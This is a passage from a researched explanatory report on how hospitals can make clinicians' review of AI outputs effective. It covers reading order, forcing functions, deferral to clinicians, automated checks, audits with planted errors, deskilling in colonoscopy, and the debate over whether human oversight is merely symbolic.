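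**Germany** still requires two human readers by law, so radiologists may use AI only in addition to them. The PRAIM researchers called for urgent efforts to include AI in screening guidelines. Their study supports giving AI to two readers, but not removing one of them. They estimated that cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody read the mammograms tagged normal. That estimate depends on the same statistical adjustment as their main result, and no woman in the study went without a human reader.

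The European guidelines recommend double reading. The main argument is that two people find more cancers than one, about 0.44 more per 1,000 women in an analysis that Lång and colleagues cite. That comparison does not show whether one person with AI is enough. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a separate expert panel considers that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading, but describes the fall in interval cancers as nonsignificant. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

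## How can a hospital make the clinician's check work and keep working?

A hospital that buys AI can do little about the software's accuracy, but it can decide when clinicians see the output, which outputs they review and what else checks the software. Researchers have tested several such arrangements, though often on small groups or on people who aren't clinicians.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

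Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested reading order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight entered their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's results, and could then change their answers. The accuracy figures below cover the findings that radiologists were most likely to agree on.

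| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
| X-rays on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, answering first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With a more accurate AI, answering first could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are more harmful than the ones it adds.

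Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI can neither mislead nor help a radiologist who never changes an answer. Those who answered first also felt that the AI sped them up less (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2), although the measured times were the same.

The display influenced the radiologists. A red triangle appeared when the AI rated a finding at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's ratings were nearly the same. For radiologists who answered before seeing the AI, the figures were 40% and 25%. A hospital that sets the threshold for a flag therefore also influences diagnoses.

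In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 doctors did better on written cases if they saw a GPT-4 system's opinion before or after giving their own answer. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. That gap could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, which could also be due to chance. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

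In the same trial, when the doctor answered first, the AI could read that answer before giving its own supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should hide the doctor's answer from the AI.

### Interfaces that force reflection

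A **cognitive forcing function** is a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives medical examples, such as checklists and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing versions on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the version, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

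On questions where the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with a forcing version. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the questions, it made no difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%), so participants must also have followed less of the AI's good advice.

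Participants tended to resist wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The gain was larger among those who enjoy mental effort, whose share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

If the software held back each result for 30 seconds, a radiologist who read 80 scans a day would spend 40 minutes waiting, unless they used the time to read the scan. Hospitals could limit the extra step to high-risk decisions. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding, or requiring a second radiologist's opinion. But if only disagreement creates extra work, radiologists have an incentive to agree. Hospitals could reduce that incentive by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

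### Training on known failures

General training on AI seems to offer weak protection against wrong advice. In Qazi's trial, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course still did worse when the advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that steps taken during a decision improve diagnosis more than teaching people about bias beforehand.

Letting people experience the system's failures may work better. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants and a simulated industrial control system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of them to wrong advice from an automated aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A radiology department could run a similar session using its own tool's past errors, such as nodules it missed behind the heart. The session takes little time, but the department would have to repeat it after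 each major software update. There is also little evidence that such training helps clinicians catch more errors.

### Sending only uncertain cases to clinicians

Sending only some cases to clinicians could save the most time. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to use the AI's answer and when to defer to a clinician. It compares the AI's scores and the clinicians' opinions with the true diagnoses to find the range of scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In a simulation on past UK mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The clinicians had made their decisions before the study, so it could not test how they would behave if they received only difficult cases.

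In the earlier example, the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 60 of its errors. If clinicians read only those 200 and caught half the errors, they would catch 30, the same as if they read all 1,000 and caught 30%. They would do a fifth of the reading, but nobody would see the other 40 errors. This arrangement also fails if a new scanner or a different group of patients makes the AI confidently wrong more often.

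Clinicians are unlikely to welcome AI handling routine cases without their review. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, no physician wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. A milder option is for clinicians to read the uncertain cases first, when they are least tired, and the rest later.

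### Automated checks

Software can check some outputs before a clinician sees them. Fixed rules behave predictably and can catch errors such as a dose above the maximum or a report on the wrong hip. Language models can look for less obvious mistakes. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Gertz and colleagues put 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports. GPT-4 found 82.7% of them, while groups of radiologists with different levels of experience found 80.0% to 89.3%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, and the fastest radiologist took 25 seconds. The radiologists knew they were looking for errors, which probably helps explain why they caught far more than the doctors in Biro's study, who caught a third of the errors in drafted messages.

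Clinicians may do better when they also see the results of such a check, as in the trial that showed doctors a traffic light based on three other models. The danger is that they may trust wrong outputs that the check misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the software flags 30 of these and 5% of the correct ones. Clinicians would see about 78 flags, and 38% of them would be right. If they assumed the other 922 outputs were fine, they would miss 20 errors.

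A Chinese expert consensus on generative AI recommends several layers of safeguards, including confidence prompts, cross-checks and final review by a doctor, according to 张 (2026) in *生成式医学人工智能伦理治理须加强*. Thirty-nine experts agreed on the recommendations, but the research team says this agreement is not evidence of better patient outcomes.

### What the override rate leaves out

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override the AI, but the count alone tells them little about whether clinicians catch its errors. If the AI errs in 5 of 100 cases and clinicians override 2, they catch at most 40% of the errors, and none if both overridden outputs were correct. A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are catching errors either. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians rejected 232 of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel assessed, but the panel judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate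 in only 17 of those 232.

The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* points out that if clinicians keep reversing the same kind of recommendation, the software or a rule behind it may need fixing. Knight also recommends recording the data, rules and recommendation at the time of each decision, because an auditor who sees only the current version can't tell what the reviewer saw. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice applies equally to a hospital whose software changes every few months.

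### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A hospital can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and counting how many the clinicians reject. If they catch 150 of 200, the rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. The interval would be wider if a few clinicians reviewed many errors each, because one person's answers tend to be alike. The hospital would need about 330 planted errors in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65% between them.

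The audit should also count how often clinicians reject correct outputs, because a clinician who rejected every output would catch every error. It should use errors the software has actually made, because invented errors may be easier to spot.

Airports use a similar method. Software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, then displays a message to the security officer that the image was fake. The method is riskier with patients. At a 75% catch rate, clinicians would accept 50 of the 200 planted errors, and the hospital would have to intercept all 50. If it missed an average of one in 100, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would reach a patient. Other staff might copy the false result from the record before anyone removed it. Clinicians could also lose time on findings that don't exist, or become so suspicious that they reject good advice.

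Planting false results about real patients is therefore hard to justify when a hospital has other ways to learn about the check.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious patients in the normal work queue | Catch rate in near-normal conditions | Staff may recognise them, and someone must remove them from the records |
| Test sessions with past cases and real AI errors | Catch rate on cases with known answers | Clinicians know it is a test and may take more care |
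| Hiding the AI's output in a random share of cases | How clinicians do without the AI, and whether it helps them overall | Those patients lose any benefit from the AI |
| Independent review of a random sample of outputs | Real errors that clinicians accepted | At a 5% error rate, reviewers must check about 4,000 outputs to find 200 errors |

Test sessions are probably the easiest place to start. UK breast screening readers already take regular tests on past mammograms through the PERFORMS scheme, and a hospital could add AI results, some of them wrong, to such a test.

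### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

A check that works at first may weaken as clinicians do less of the work unaided. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the video. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

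In the second period, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI, so doctors couldn't assign the easier patients to one group. But the study had no comparison centres without AI, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate without AI in the first period. AI usually raises detection in trials, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate in both groups. Doctors may also have lost skill, with AI making up only part of the loss.

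The study can't show whether the detection rate fell because of lost ability, workload or a habit of waiting for the software to point things out. ABC Color's *Las academias europeas reclaman más control sobre la IA en sanidad* (2026) goes further, reporting that, according to Europe's science and medical academies, doctors' ability to detect polyps without AI fell by 20%. That figure is roughly the relative fall in the detection rate. Habit might explain part of the fall, since Troya and colleagues found in 2022 that endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when software marked polyps.

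Later publications have not settled the question. A 2026 letter, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, urges caution about the Polish result but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, calls the evidence on long-term effects scarce. The trial tracked the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure Norway's national registry already uses to monitor quality.

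Hospitals could track a similar figure for work done without AI. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period, which is feasible for a large department but not for one doctor. Keeping some sessions free of AI would provide the data and let doctors practise, but those patients would go without the software's help.

### Is human review only symbolic?

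Several recent articles argue that better procedures won't be enough. In *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues called human review more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. According to Pakenham-Walsh's (2026) summary, in *Who's really in the loop?* they argue that clinicians lack the conditions to question the software properly, and that a single reviewer can't see harms to particular groups. They add that constant human oversight is unrealistic in poorer countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients.

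Their point about groups is convincing. University Hospital Dresden's *SherlockMS and the Case of the Blind Watchdog* illustrates it with the US software, described earlier, that underestimated Black patients' needs. But "symbolic" is too strong for errors about individual patients. Clinicians at the Hopkins hospitals rejected about three-quarters of false sepsis alarms, and those in Kenya rejected 40% of bad advice. The clinicians stopped some errors, but too few for a hospital to rely on them alone.

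Abulibdeh and colleagues want clinicians to treat AI as one voice in a discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and legal responsibility to move from clinicians to the organisations that build and use the tools. None of these changes would directly help clinicians catch more AI errors, but a hospital that had to pay for the errors its clinicians accepted would have a stronger reason to measure how often they catch them.

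Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen take a more practical approach in a comment in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their four conditions for effective oversight, as listed in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, are knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene, which are close to those of Crootof and her co-authors. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for these conditions from the purchase of a tool until its retirement. For example, a hospital could measure how long a careful review takes before deciding how many scans to assign each radiologist.

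Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that current oversight depends too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Medical Economics reports that an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* goes further, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding people to correct its errors is likely to make care worse.

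### The case for keeping the clinician

The *JAMA* argument fits many of the experiments, including Fogliato's, in which the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists using it were right on 90% or 91%. But the argument applies only where AI is consistently better, and much of the evidence comes from written cases or single images. BMJ Future Health's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI can outperform doctors who use it, but says that such studies do not reflect the breadth and depth of clinical practice. A doctor at the bedside can notice that the patient looks much sicker than the record suggests.

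Clinicians may also be the only outside check on some tools. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that emergency departments often use risk scores that hospitals developed locally and no regulator has reviewed, and that general-purpose language models in primary care are often unregulated too. Without a clinician's check, patients would depend on software that nobody independent had tested.

In a report published in autumn 2026, Europe's academies call for "strict human supervision" of high-risk health AI, according to Infobae's *Expertos europeos reclaman una "supervisión humana estricta" para la IA sanitaria* (2026). ABC Color reports that they also consider it premature to let AI alone decide the order in which emergency patients receive care, and that they want independent supervision, audits and incident reporting. They therefore do not expect clinicians to do all the checking. Researchers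 at ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme, report that the public also wants people to stay in control, but warn that AI can undermine human judgment and that oversight becomes superficial without care.

An imperfect review can still be worthwhile. If an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 outputs and clinicians catch a third of the errors, they stop about 17. The review then reduces total errors as long as clinicians wrongly change fewer than 17 correct outputs. A hospital can measure both the errors caught and the errors introduced in the same audit. If clinicians introduce more errors than they remove, the hospital has reason to redesign the review or to ask whether the task needs one.
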